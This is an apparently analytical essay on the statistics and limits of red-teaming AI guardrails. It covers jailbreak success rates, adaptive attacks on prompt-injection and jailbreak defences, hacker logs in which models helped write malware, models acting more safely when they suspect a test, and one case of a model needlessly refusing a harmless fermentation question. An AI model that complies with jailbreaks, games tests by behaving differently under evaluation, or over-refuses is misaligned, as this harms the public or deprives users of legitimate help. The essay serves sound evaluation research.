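A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. On average, testing one copy until it failed would take 1,141,550 years, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

Engineers had hoped to save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an experiment in which six repairs cut one program's failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to under 0.1 per cent. Even if the trend continued perfectly, engineers would have to fix 23 bugs before the program met the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

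Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion from Bayesian statistics. They considered an observer who begins with no useful knowledge of a system and then watches it run for $t_0$ hours without failure. Under their way of representing ignorance, the chance that it runs for another $t$ hours without failure is

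$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent. By the same formula, guardrails that survive 1,000 hours of red teaming have about a 1 per cent chance of surviving the next 100,000 hours of similar attack. People can object to this way of representing ignorance because it gives very high failure rates as much weight as low ones, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that no reasonable alternative would close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

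An observer who already had good reasons for confidence would get a better answer, but mostly because of those reasons. In one of their examples, someone who wants to conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours essentially has to believe it before testing starts. A developer's record adds only a little support. If a method has succeeded in all $n$ previous uses and we know nothing else, the estimated chance that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so after ten successes out of ten, the estimated chance of failure is still one in twelve.

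Aviation authorities responded by setting no numerical requirement for software errors. They certified software on the quality of its development, which Littlewood and Strigini considered far from sufficient. Under British nuclear guidance, designers were never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the rest of the plant had to provide the remaining safety. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that a later international standard, IEC 61508, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that extremely low failure rates are hard to demonstrate that way.

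Guardrails differ from flight software in two ways that affect testing. First, testing is easier because a developer can send a model prompts far faster than real users do. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second. Automated attackers can use this speed, but human experts can't work a thousand times faster. Second, testing is harder because attackers search for inputs that make a guardrail fail, whereas an aircraft's inputs come from the weather and a pilot who isn't trying to make the software fail.

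### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

The calculations so far record only whether each answer was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from the harmless answers by measuring how probable a harmful output was for each request, even when the model almost always refused. Two models that both pass a test can score very differently on this measure if one of them came close to failing.

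Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Among the most dangerous requests, the logarithm of the fraction of requests that exceed a given score falls roughly along a straight line:

$$\log P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

One forecasting method fits a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extends it. Its forecast for the worst of 90,000 requests, for instance, is the score that only one request in 90,000 should exceed.

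For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, forecasts made from a sample of 900 requests were within a factor of ten of the true risk for 90,000 requests 86 per cent of the time. Across all the test sizes tried, forecasts for the worst request were that accurate 72 per cent of the time. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. Accuracy within a factor of ten is enough to warn a developer of trouble, but not to show that a risk is just below some limit.

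Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because computing that is much cheaper than sampling thousands of answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a cheaper way to estimate the chance of any harmful answer. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, then correct for the alteration. If the original produces answer $x_i$ with probability $P(x_i)$ and the copy with probability $Q(x_i)$, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, their estimate from $k$ answers is

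$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

One method could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples, a tenth to a twentieth of what ordinary testing would need. It requires access to the model's internals, so a developer can use it more easily than an outside tester.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) forecast the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds within $N$ attempts. They used data from 100 attempts to predict the share at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a naive baseline. They also found that an attack that did worse than another on the first attempt could overtake it by the fifteenth, so a short test can rank attacks wrongly. But their method needs some successful attempts to extrapolate from.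 If every attempt fails, the best fit is a success rate of zero.

The most realistic forecasts come from OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Williams and colleagues replayed real ChatGPT conversations with a new model writing the next reply, then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with those after release. The median error across several releases was a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, the worst forecast was 21 times too low, and on the main statistical measure the forecasts did no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. They did better on the behaviours whose rates changed most. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages and that red teaming is still necessary for those.

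All these forecasts extrapolate from a sample of prompts to more prompts of the same kind. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt, and Feng and colleagues warn that their estimates may change with the set of requests. Forecasting makes it easier to look for rare failures among the kinds of prompts that testers already have.

### Clustered prompts, changing systems and unrepresentative samples

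The rule of three assumes independent trials, but people often write test prompts in families, by varying a template. If a model refuses one member of a family, it will probably refuse the others. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of prompts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average size of a family and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts then count as about 153 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.57 to about 2 per cent. Kaur treats this adjustment as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

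Sampling several answers to each prompt causes a similar confusion. In a 2023 test of Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one harmful answer. Kaur points out that this gives a rate per prompt, and that readers can't use it to calculate the rate per answer, which matters because users receive individual answers.

Testing each prompt only once can also miss many requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely response. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it answered 74 per cent of the requests harmfully at least once.

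The calculations also assume that the system stays the same. But repairs can add flaws, as the Multics team found in Phoenix, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. They see no way to rule this out except running the repaired program for a long time. So if a developer retrains a classifier halfway through 1,000 clean hours, a cautious reader should count only the last 500, which doubles the bound to 6 breaks per 1,000 hours. Developers reasonably object that most updates are improvements, but their confidence then comes partly from what they know about the update, not from the clean hours alone.

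How people use a model also changes. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more over one model's lifetime than from that model to the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting its systems then. Attackers learn new methods, so even an unchanged model can become easier to break.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the sample is representative. A clean result on one population of prompts places no limit on the harm rate in another unless something links the two. Angell and colleagues show that rewording a request can be enough to move between populations. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective, and the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the chance went from about one in a million to 19 per cent.

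Kaur compared two public lists of harmful prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the prompts on the lists were about three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. The lists therefore don't represent ordinary use, but they may still resemble real attacks, as intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Without one, the claim that attackers will do no better than the testers depends on what we know about each group's skill, time and motives.

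## Whether test attackers stand in for real ones

After 25 clean weeks of testing, the limit of 11 per cent on the next tester's chance of success applies to criminals only if they are no better at breaking the guardrails than the testers. If criminals are three times as likely to succeed, their limit is about 33 per cent. A clean test provides no evidence of how criminals' chance of success compares with the testers'.

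Testers and real attackers can differ in skill, time, access, motive and numbers, and in how freely they can adapt to the defence. If the testers are weaker, a test that finds no breaks makes the guardrails look better than they are. Stronger testers may find breaks that exaggerate the danger, but when they find none, the result is more convincing.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The best-measured difference between test attackers and real ones is that real attackers are free to adapt to the defence. People who propose a new defence often test it on a fixed list of published attacks that worked on an older model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences. Most of these defences had let almost nothing through in their designers' own tests, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against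 most of them. Against two of the defences, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time and adaptive ones more than 95 per cent.

Some of these defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. The team also held a contest with over 500 human participants, who broke the defences in every scenario. The fixed attacks had not succeeded in any of them.

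A good score against fixed attacks is therefore very weak evidence about attackers who adapt, because weak defences get good scores too. But the study doesn't show how hard the defences were to break. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, since they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all. They argue that if a cluster of processors can overcome a defence in a day, nobody should call it secure in the way a cipher is. A developer who claims only that its guardrails are adequate against amateurs could reply that amateurs don't have that much computing power. The team also tested each defence on its own, whereas a company like Anthropic uses several layers.

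Expert red teams routinely adapt their attacks, so this criticism applies more to benchmark scores than to bug bounties. But a bounty ends, and the developer may change the guardrails afterwards. Attackers can keep adapting to the version the public uses.

### The skill of real attackers

Real attackers seem to be less sophisticated than expert testers, at least in how they prompt. The most direct evidence is *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), by Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) explains that Talos studied logs of hackers' prompts to AI coding tools, which the hackers had exposed online by accident. The hackers had used AI models to write malware, run scams and look for vulnerabilities. Talos saw no sophisticated attempts to trick the models, and most of the hackers got them to comply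 anyway.

The guardrails did stop some requests. When novices of doubtful intent asked for help with attacking a company's systems, models often required proof of authorisation. In other cases a refusal achieved little. One model resisted helping a user build a tool to flood servers with traffic, but only after supplying a basic version. Another user, refused by a guarded model, switched to an uncensored one that did the work. A red team testing the guarded model would have counted that refusal as a success, even though the attack went ahead.

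The hackers' gains depended largely on what they already knew. Novices got malicious software that technically worked but they could barely improve, while experts built systems that surprised Talos. So a tester who prompts exactly as a criminal would can still misjudge the uplift if the tester is much better or worse than the criminal at using the answer.

Other practitioners also report that simple methods are common. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's AI red team found basic techniques often work as well as mathematically optimised ones. It cites a study of 100 web pages that may have been built to fool a phishing detector, where the attackers relied on simple changes to the pages. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) notes that real attacks are often less sophisticated than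 those in academic papers.

Attackers have no reason to use more skill than a job requires. If something easy worked, the logs are evidence that the guardrails were weak, but little evidence of what the same people would have done against stronger ones. The logs also come from people who exposed them, and more careful attackers may be more capable. So we can't conclude from the logs that expert testing is harsher than real attacks and that a clean result therefore errs on the safe side. The logs also concern hacking, where a criminal and a defender can make the same request for opposite reasons, so guardrails on biological weapons might hold up better.

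In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched a year of real AI-enabled attacks to a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. The patterns they found are another reason for caution, because they challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication is a measure of the risk.

Attackers can also use jailbreaks they couldn't have written themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that handmade jailbreaks circulate widely on online forums. A novice who copies one is, for that purpose, as capable as the person who wrote it. Testers therefore have to match the best attacker who publishes, rather than the average attacker.

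### Time and numbers

In 2023, more than 2,000 people attacked leading chatbots at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reports that each session lasted 50 minutes. If everyone had one session, the total was about 1,700 hours, more than in the Fable 5 bounty, but the event didn't test what one person could do in a second hour. Real attackers can take much longer. One operator in the Talos logs worked through 64 sessions with an AI model, and another group ran campaigns over several months.

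A short session also changes what people look for. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six early exercises and found that some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Harms that were harder to produce may have gone untested. Too little time makes a clean result look more reassuring than it should, especially for the harms that take longest to produce.

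A shortage of testers biases the result in the same direction. Suppose each attacker, working independently, has a 1 per cent chance of finding a universal jailbreak. A test with 25 people of the same ability has a 78 per cent chance of coming out clean:

$$0.99^{25} \approx 0.78$$

But if 1,000 such attackers try after release, the chance that all of them fail is $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. Real attackers aren't independent, because many will try the same ideas, so the true chance that at least one succeeds is lower than this calculation implies.

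### Access and motive

Testers often have better access than attackers. Feffer and colleagues found that developers sometimes gave experts versions of a model without its guardrails, which outsiders would have no way to study. Testers can also send thousands of suspicious prompts without worrying, as attackers must, that the company will close their accounts. If testers with these advantages still find nothing, that is stronger evidence that the guardrails work than if outsiders had found nothing.

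Attackers have some advantages of their own. Axios reports that some of the hackers in the Talos study appeared to be using compromised business accounts. A test from an ordinary account might not show how well monitoring works against an intruder who looks like an established customer. Attackers can also combine models, which is how the Trajectory Labs testers got their four exploits. A test of one model misses such combinations. As CSET points out, it also omits the network that a hacker is trying to enter, although the uplift depends partly on how well defended that network is.

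Motive is the hardest to compare. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, a report for policymakers on the 2024 conference, describes an exercise in which 48 of nearly 500 participants shared $7,850 in bounties, about $164 each. One bug bounty for ordinary software, which appears in the Talos logs, offered $1,200 to $1,600 for a single flaw of the most serious kind. People who could earn that elsewhere had little financial reason to spend days on a chatbot. Finding no flaws is weaker evidence when rewards are low, though some people attack models for fun or reputation.

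Test attackers' motives can also inflate the number of breaks, because a bounty hunter only needs an answer that a judge will accept as dangerous, even if it wouldn't work for a criminal.

### Success rates that mislead

Red teams often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that they got a model to answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that figures with this name can measure very different things. In one study they examined, a new attack scored 89 per cent and an older one 31 per cent. But the new attack had 392 answers to choose from for each request, and the older one had a single answer. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time will work at least once in 392 attempts with a probability of

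$$1-0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$$

It was therefore impossible to tell from the scores which attack was better. Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreaks and gave them, unaltered, to one of the models tested there. They collected 50 answers to each request and counted the request as successful if any answer was harmful. By that measure, 83 per cent of the requests succeeded. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88 per cent, though with a different judge. Repeating a plain request may therefore work about as well as using a sophisticated jailbreak.

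Test requests wrongly labeled as harmful can make guardrails look worse than they are. Some of those 160 "harmful" requests asked for nothing forbidden. One, for example, asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break the developer's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two.

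The judge, which is often another language model, adds errors of its own. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected score is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and a judge labels about 80 per cent of the answers from each correctly. The measured success rates are still different, at 46 per cent for the first system and 60 per cent for the second. This is because the judge recognises 76 per cent of the real successes against the first system and 90 per cent against the second, and wrongly counts 16 per cent of the failed attacks on the first as successes, compared with 30 per cent on the second.

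A clean result can be misleading if the judge misses successful attacks. If it detects only 76 per cent of them, the upper limit on the attack success rate from 520 clean answers rises from 0.57 to about 0.76 per cent. This small correction assumes that the judge misses successes at random. If it never detected successes from some new kind of attack, the result would be clean however often that attack worked.

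### Jailbreaks with useless answers

A model can also comply with a dangerous request but give a wrong answer. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a scoring method to detect this. It divides an answer into steps, checks each one against web searches, checks that the steps are in a workable order, and rates whether someone could follow them.

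They applied the method to samples of answers that four public collections had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected between 22.1 and 51.0 per cent of the sampled answers in three of the collections, and none of the 77 in the fourth. The samples were small, at 49 to 77 answers each, and a rejection means only that the new method disagreed with the old label.

In another test, Wu and colleagues used 154 model answers that were deliberately wrong but made to look helpful. Five existing judging methods accepted between 57 and 96 per cent of them as successful jailbreaks. The new method still accepted 42 per cent, so it probably lets many useless answers through. A later check also found that answers could pass without the details someone would need to act on them.

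Many published success rates therefore overstate how much usable help attackers got. Stricter scoring corrects this, but it can also reduce the number of breaks to zero, as it did in the Trajectory Labs count, which was eleven, four or zero depending on the scoring. Whether that is reasonable depends on the claim being tested. A useless answer adds little to the expected harm, so it hardly counts against risk adequacy, but it does count against the claim that nobody can get past the guardrails, because the same jailbreak may get a correct answer next time. Wu and colleagues accept that for some requests, such as those about making biological weapons, evaluators may want to treat anything except a refusal as a failure.

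### Models that recognise a test

The model itself may behave differently under test. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous runs in which its reasoning mentioned a suspicion of being tested, and in 39 per cent of the other hazardous runs. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues studied 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) and warn that a model can be less safe in use than its behaviour under test suggests.

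It is less clear whether recognising the test causes the safer behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, citing one study in which recognising the test raised refusals in Kimi K2.5 and another that found little effect in several open models. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suppressed the neurons that were most active when one model remarked on being tested. The model then refused less often, but partly because the same neurons contribute directly to refusals.

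If the effect is real, clean test results tend to overstate how well the guardrails work. The effect may be weaker for red teaming than for benchmarks, because a real attacker's prompts can look as artificial as a tester's.

### The critics and the practitioners

The best-known case against red teaming is a 2024 paper by Feffer and colleagues. They found no agreement about what red teams should look for, who should be on them or what they should publish. Many exercises defined their threat model only as finding "harmful" behaviour. They concluded that offering red teaming as the answer to every safety worry verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. They also proposed questions for future exercises, including whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's. Nobody can answer that unless the developer has said who the adversary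 is. Some of this criticism is out of date. Anthropic, for example, now publishes testers' hours, numbers of attempts and disputed breaks.

Majumdar and colleagues object that red teams mostly attack finished models. The armed forces used red teaming to challenge plans before carrying them out. The researchers want AI red teaming to start when someone first proposes a system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and to cover the people and software around the model until the system is retired.

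The *Almanack* makes the complaint more bluntly under the heading "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". DEF CON Franklin argues that a collection of great hacks has not made systems secure, and calls for the field to move beyond "penetrate and patch". Sven Cattell, who ran the conference's red-teaming exercises, writes in the same report that testers can't tell what counts as a flaw because developers have not properly documented what their models are supposed to do. He prefers permanent schemes for reporting flaws, like those for ordinary software, and would judge security by whether breaks are expensive and short-lived.

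Microsoft's red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, concedes much of this in its reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues agree that testers should examine whole products, and they start from a possible harm and work backwards to the attack. They accept that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. But they don't think benchmarks can replace red teams, because a benchmark measures harms already defined, and a new model may be capable of others.

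Microsoft recommends giving priority to simple attacks, because real adversaries are more likely to try them. Nasr and colleagues want evaluators to use the strongest attacks they can devise. Microsoft's advice is sensible for a company that has limited time and wants to prevent harm soon, since fixing the flaws that simple attacks exploit protects against most of the people in the Talos logs. It is poor advice for a company that wants to rely on a test that finds no flaws, because a team that tries only the methods attackers use now will find nothing once the developer has blocked them, and attackers will then have a reason to try something else.

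## Measuring the cost of a break instead of ruling one out

Good safes are rated by how many minutes they resist attack, not guaranteed to be impossible to open. In the United States the best-known ratings come from UL, a laboratory whose staff attack a sample safe with a listed set of tools. A TL-15 rating means they failed to get in within 15 minutes. For TL-30 they have 30 minutes and a longer list of tools, and for TRTL-30 they can also use a cutting torch. The testers study the maker's drawings first, and the clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe.

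This is a claim of bounded adequacy, with the threat model stated on the label. A failed attack supports the claim well because steel is predictable. If a drill needs 20 minutes to get through one plate, it will need about 20 minutes for another of the same kind. The delay is also useful because it gives someone time to respond. A jeweller whose alarm brings the police in ten minutes doesn't need a safe that would hold out for a day. The Common Criteria applies much the same idea to computer products by assigning points for attack potential.

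If testers could put a comparable number on a guarded model, a clean result would establish something after all, though less than absolute adequacy.

### Why failed attacks count for a cipher

Ciphers show how much a record of failed attacks can support. Nobody has proved that AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic, is hard to break. People came to trust it mainly because able cryptographers attacked it for years and made little progress. The best attack published in its first decade against the full 128-bit version cut the work of finding a key from 2<sup>128</sup> trials to about 2<sup>126</sup>, which is still far too many to carry out.

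Those failures accumulate as evidence because everyone was attacking the same cipher. The design of AES is public and hasn't changed since the US government adopted it in 2001. Anthropic, by contrast, released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, and a developer can retrain a classifier between releases. The details of the classifiers are also mostly secret, which makes an attacker's job harder but makes an outsider's failure less informative, because the outsider may not have known where to look.

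Cryptographers also had strong incentives to break AES, since doing so would make anyone's career. Jailbreakers have weaker incentives, although these are growing. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the testing firm's public record of its results, reports 19 red-teaming contests since September 2024 and over $1 million in prizes.

Long exposure to attack helps show that a system is secure, but it can mislead, even in cryptography. SIKE, a scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, was based on a 2011 design and had reached a late stage of an official competition when two researchers broke it in 2022. Their attack took about an hour on a single processor core. A version of a language model gets only months of exposure before its successor replaces it.

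Above all, guardrails lack a theory of weakness. A weakness in a cipher is any way of finding the key faster than trying every key. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, so cryptographers can attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin is left. The nearest equivalent for a model would be to switch off its layers of guardrails one at a time. But Adam Gleave, chief executive of the research non-profit FAR.AI, warned in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the layers tend to fail together. Probes, for example, read the same internal activity that the model relies on, so an attack that works on one may work on both. Testers therefore can't work out the strength of the whole from the strength of each layer.

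Failed attacks are persuasive evidence that a cipher is secure, but few of the reasons for this apply to a guarded model. That leaves the more modest approach used to test safes, which is to state the attackers' tools and measure the effort they need to break in.

### FAR.AI's price list

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI measured effort in dollars. They collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software that can combine them in over 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose 500 more. The team tried all 1,500 on the main models of four companies in June and July 2026.

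The team wrote 72 test requests for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for dangerous technical detail without stating a purpose, and half were openly harmful. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested them in stages. A combination first had to work on four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of another 24. Combinations that passed both stages were tested on all 72, and those that worked on at least 75 per cent counted as universal jailbreaks for that domain.

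| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with about 6 per cent of the random ones. Yet the expert and the random search did best in much the same domains, so Timm and colleagues think expertise made attacks on existing weak points more effective instead of uncovering new ones.

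The team used an automated judge to decide which answers counted as successful jailbreaks, and a check against human labels found that it missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes. If it missed them at random, a jailbreak would need to work on about 98 per cent of requests to score 75. The misses probably weren't random, but the effective bar was still likely higher than the stated one. The judge's miss rate against the strongest models is unknown, because the 200 answers the team checked from earlier Claude and GPT models contained no successful jailbreaks.

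The ranking looks solid. F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026), an August bulletin from a security company with its own index, also put Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. The order may not last, though. In a later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 was third and Fable 5.1 was seventh. Unlike a safe, which keeps its rating because it doesn't change, these models are replaced by new versions.

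### Pricing a break that nobody found

The $58 is simple to compute. It is the money that FAR.AI spent on queries to Grok 4.5 divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which implies a total of about $3,700 for all 63. But a real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten near-copies of the same trick are not ten separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tries combinations one at a time, gives each a quick screen of eight requests, and pays for a full test of 103 only if it passes. In simplified form, the expected cost is

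$$C \approx c \times k \times \frac{N}{W} \times r$$

Here $c$ is the price of one query and $k$ is the average number of queries per combination. $N$ is the number of combinations tested, and $W$ is roughly the number that would pass both the screen and the full test, so the attacker has to try about $N/W$ combinations. The last factor, $r$, raises the cost when the successes are near-copies.

By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost between $102 and $206 in the four domains where the team found any, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost between $307 and $581. The models rank in the same order as before, but the prices and the order of the domains are different. Cyber was Grok's most expensive domain by this method, but it was the cheapest in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), at an average of $24.

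For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, $W$ is zero, so the formula gives an infinite cost. The team therefore sets $W$ to 3, the upper limit under the rule of three for 1,000 failures. An attacker would then have to try about 333 combinations on average, at a cost of $14,200.

FAR.AI describes this as the minimum an attacker would have to spend, with 95 per cent confidence. That slightly overstates the result, because the bound is on the average cost and some attackers will succeed for less. If the true average were exactly $14,200, an attacker who spent up to a third of that would have a 28 per cent chance of success.

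The figure also depends more on the test than on the model. Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where random search found nothing either. If they had tried ten times as many combinations and all had failed, the bound would have been ten times as high, even though the guardrails were the same. The bound is also proportional to the price of a query, so a developer who halved its prices would halve the measured cost of a break.

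The number is still useful. Like the rating on a safe, it applies to a specified attacker with specified tools, and it distinguishes models that anyone can break for little money from models that withstood the same attacks.

### A floor and not a certificate

FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", mainly because it excludes adaptive attacks. Running them against every model and request would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the strongest models. In the earlier comparison of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, most of the attacks that still worked were adaptive, so the leaderboard omits the kind of attack most likely to break its two winners.

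The dollar figures also leave out the attacker's labour and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so for anyone else they measure relative difficulty, not a market price. The team didn't check whether the jailbroken models' answers were correct. If jailbreaking made a model less capable, a cheap jailbreak might not be worth having. Gleave described one study in which accuracy fell by up to 92 per cent and a more recent one in which the loss almost vanished for the newest models. He concluded that nobody should rely on this loss as a safeguard.

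The same caution shaped the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which FAR.AI published with the leaderboard. Under it, no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks should reliably get help with weapons of mass harm or cyberattacks. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure. Developers can meet it with defences that their competitors have already described and deployed, so a model that fails is open to attacks that other companies have shown how to stop.

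Such a standard could still reward excessive caution, since a developer can pass it with a very wide safety margin. Gleave said that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to a weaker model. FAR.AI's measure doesn't count such refusals. The Safety Index, which Artificial Analysis introduced on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026), does. The index combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which uses common jailbreak techniques. It scores models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. But the score doesn't show how long an attacker would need to break a model's guardrails.

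In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, researchers at the policy institute GovAI say that there is no agreed way to judge whether guardrails work or to compare them between models. Breaks also need to be graded by severity before anyone can compare their costs, and the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a scale for this, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

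### Hours of expert work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own experts take to find a jailbreak, including through the adaptive attacks that FAR.AI left out. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its red team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but finding them is getting harder for some models and some kinds of request. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier.

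Xander Davies, who leads the red team, gave similar figures in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). He reported that the time needed to break the guardrails rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. He also found that breaking the guardrails on biology took 5 hours, while breaking those on other harmful content took 10 minutes. The time to break therefore depends on both the model and the subject, and a developer who quotes the biology figure for the whole model overstates the strength of its other guardrails.

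How much can two such times establish? Suppose that each came from a single campaign and that breaks arrive at a constant rate. Then even if two models are equally strong, the chance that one takes at least $k$ times as long as the other is

$$\frac{2}{1+k}$$

For a 42-fold gap (7 hours against 10 minutes), that chance is just under 5 per cent. So the improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Expert search times may well vary less than this assumption implies, because experts build on what they learn, and the evidence for an improvement would then be stronger. Timing several independent teams on the same model would reduce the uncertainty more than timing one team on each of many models.

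The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that Davies's team had recently got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. FAR.AI tested two OpenAI models over the next two months and found no universal jailbreak in either. The results may not conflict, because the models may have been different and the newspaper doesn't say whether the break was universal. But six hours of an expert's time costs far less than FAR.AI's $14,000, even at a high hourly rate. Gleave estimates that finding a universal jailbreak in the strongest models takes a determined expert weeks.

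### One attempt and many

Gray Swan instead reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In its November 2026 results for requests about chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9 and 6.2 per cent. In a public contest the same month, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

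Small rates like these sound reassuring until someone tries again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would grow quickly:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1.4% | 13% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 6.2% | 47% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The contest's results suggest that attempts aren't independent, so this calculation may be wrong to imply that anyone with a free weekend could probably break even the best model. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, or about 1,260 each, and 2.8 per cent of the messages produced a break. If every message had the same chance, practically anyone who sent 1,260 would succeed. But only 1,179 people, about a quarter, got a break, and they averaged 133 breaks each.

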